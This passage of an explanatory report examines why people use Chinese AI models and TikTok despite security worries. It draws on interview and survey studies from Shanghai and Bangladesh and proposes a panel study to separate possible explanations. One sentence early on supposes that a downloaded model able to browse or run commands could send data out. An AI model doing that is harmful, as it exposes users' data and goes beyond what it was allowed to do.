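| A copy on the user's own computer | They stay on the computer, unless the user connects the model to other systems | Answers may be slanted or faulty |

Airbnb is in the second row because a provider based in the United States runs the models it uses. The search company Perplexity also belonged there when it began offering DeepSeek's R1 model from American and European data centers in January 2025. According to PYMNTS, Perplexity also made its own version, R1 1776, which was meant to give unbiased answers.

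Running a model on local computers doesn't make it trustworthy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models can spread Communist Party ideology and security flaws even without any action by Beijing. A downloaded model that can browse the web or run commands might also send data out, so there is good reason to check the actions it proposes. Still, a manager very worried about Chinese data collection could, without contradiction, ban the DeepSeek app from staff phones and run DeepSeek's model on the company's own computers.

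### Users in Shanghai and students in Bangladesh

In two small studies, researchers asked people why they chose particular AI tools, which download figures don't show. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek to American ones such as ChatGPT.

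Their reasons were rarely technical. Several wanted their data to stay in China, and an office worker said she wouldn't know whom to complain to if it leaked to the United States. A high school teacher said that choosing Doubao felt like supporting her own team. These users were treating American AI as a kind of security issue and connecting it with their own choices, which most Americans don't do when asked open questions about AI's risks.

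Some users worried about both the American and Chinese governments. One graduate student used DeepSeek because she feared ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government, but switched to ChatGPT to complain about her university so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A survey question about which country's AI she trusts more would not have shown that her choice depended on which government she was hiding the information from.

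The 17 out of 20 is not an estimate of Chinese opinion. Even with a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger because the researchers recruited people through community contacts and an open call in one wealthy city. OpenAI also didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so convenience may have influenced the preference. Interviews like these are useful for finding reasons to ask about in a larger survey.

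Sousa Pinto, Abreu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring DeepSeek Adoption in Higher Education in Bangladesh*, surveyed 202 university students online in April 2025. They measured "geopolitical concern", which combined views on national security risks, dependence on foreign technology and their country's strategic alignment. They estimated how this concern and other attitudes related to students' intention to use DeepSeek.

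Students' belief that DeepSeek would help with their academic work was the strongest predictor of their intention to use it. Value for money also mattered, as might be expected where a ChatGPT subscription can cost more than a tenth of the average monthly income. Many students were uneasy about the Chinese government's oversight, but concern about privacy had no clear relationship with their intention to use DeepSeek.

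The paper's abstract and results section seem to conflict on geopolitical concern. The abstract says that such concern indirectly reduced students' intention to use DeepSeek. But the results section reports that more concerned students trusted DeepSeek more, and that students who trusted it more had a stronger intention to use it. Since privacy concern had no clear effect, the indirect effect of geopolitical concern should be positive. One possible reason for the link between concern and trust is that the measure mixed different worries. A student who wants Bangladesh to depend less on American companies could score high on geopolitical concern and like DeepSeek for that reason.

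The study could also have missed a small effect of privacy, because in a random sample of 202 people even a simple correlation must exceed about 0.14 to be statistically significant. Sousa Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what students said rather than what they did. Their study is evidence that people can be uneasy about a tool's origin and still plan to use it, but not of how often this happens among Bangladeshi students, let alone Americans.

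### Why worry and use can coexist

The gap between stated concern and use has at least four possible explanations: people don't think about security when choosing, they think their own risk is small, they expect the government to handle it, or the users are not the people who are worried.

People may forget about security when they install a chatbot. Americans seldom mention it when asked open-ended questions about AI, and app stores emphasize features and ratings. When a company hides a model's origin, its customers can't take that origin into account. But some users in the Shanghai interviews do think about where their data goes, so forgetting about security can't explain every case.

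People may also think that a foreign government has no use for their own messages. Someone could believe that China learns something valuable from a hundred million American accounts and still see no harm in adding one more, since it makes almost no difference. That reasoning is sound for one person but harms the country if everyone follows it. It may explain much of why people use these services despite the warnings, but none of the surveys of American opinion described so far asked people to rate the danger to the country and to themselves separately.

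Nearly all Americans in Gallup's survey wanted the government to handle such threats, which gives some indirect support to the idea that people keep using these products because they expect it to act. They might assume that officials consider an app safe enough if it is in the app store. Companies have another reason to wait for a rule, because a company that gives up cheap models on its own may lose business to competitors that keep them. But only 12% of TikTok users supported a ban in 2025, so most of them were not waiting for the government to take the app away.

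That figure is far lower than the one for non-users, which is the best evidence that many users aren't worried. If a third of adults use TikTok and 12% of those users support a ban, only about 4% of adults both use the app and want it banned. Other users may be worried but still oppose a ban. It's also unclear whether people avoid TikTok because they worry about China, or whether people who enjoy TikTok persuade themselves that it's harmless.

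### What linked data would show

National totals can't separate these explanations because they don't show whether the same people are both worried and using the product. If a% of the public is worried and b% uses an app, the share doing both must be

at least a + b − 100 (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of a and b.

In 2025, 49% of adults called TikTok a threat to national security, and a third used it. The share who did both could be anywhere from zero to 33%. If no users were worried, there would be no gap between opinion and behavior to explain. Even if all of them were, the totals wouldn't show whether they had forgotten the danger, thought it didn't apply to them or expected the government to deal with it.

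Researchers could study why people use apps despite security warnings by surveying a panel and then, with the panel's permission, recording which apps they use over the next six months. The survey would ask whether people think the apps endanger the country, whether they feel at risk themselves, and whether they expect the government to remove a dangerous app. A random half of the panel could also get a reminder about data security whenever they were about to install a new app.

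| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People don't think of security | The reminder reduces use among people who had said they were worried |
| They judge their own risk to be small | Among people equally worried about the country, those who see little danger to themselves use the app more |
| They expect the government to act | Worried people who trust the government to remove dangerous apps use the app more than other worried people |
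| The users are not the people who are worried | People who were worried at the start use the app much less |

More than one of these could be true. Asking about worries before recording use would also reduce how much people adjust their opinions to fit what they already do, especially for a newly released app.

The panel might lack the people whose behavior matters most, because those who let researchers monitor their phones are probably less worried about privacy than those who refuse. The panel would also need to be large. If 2% of people used DeepSeek, a panel of 2,000 would include only about 40 users, too few to compare four explanations. Researchers could recruit extra DeepSeek users, or start with TikTok, which would have more than 600 users in a panel of the same size.
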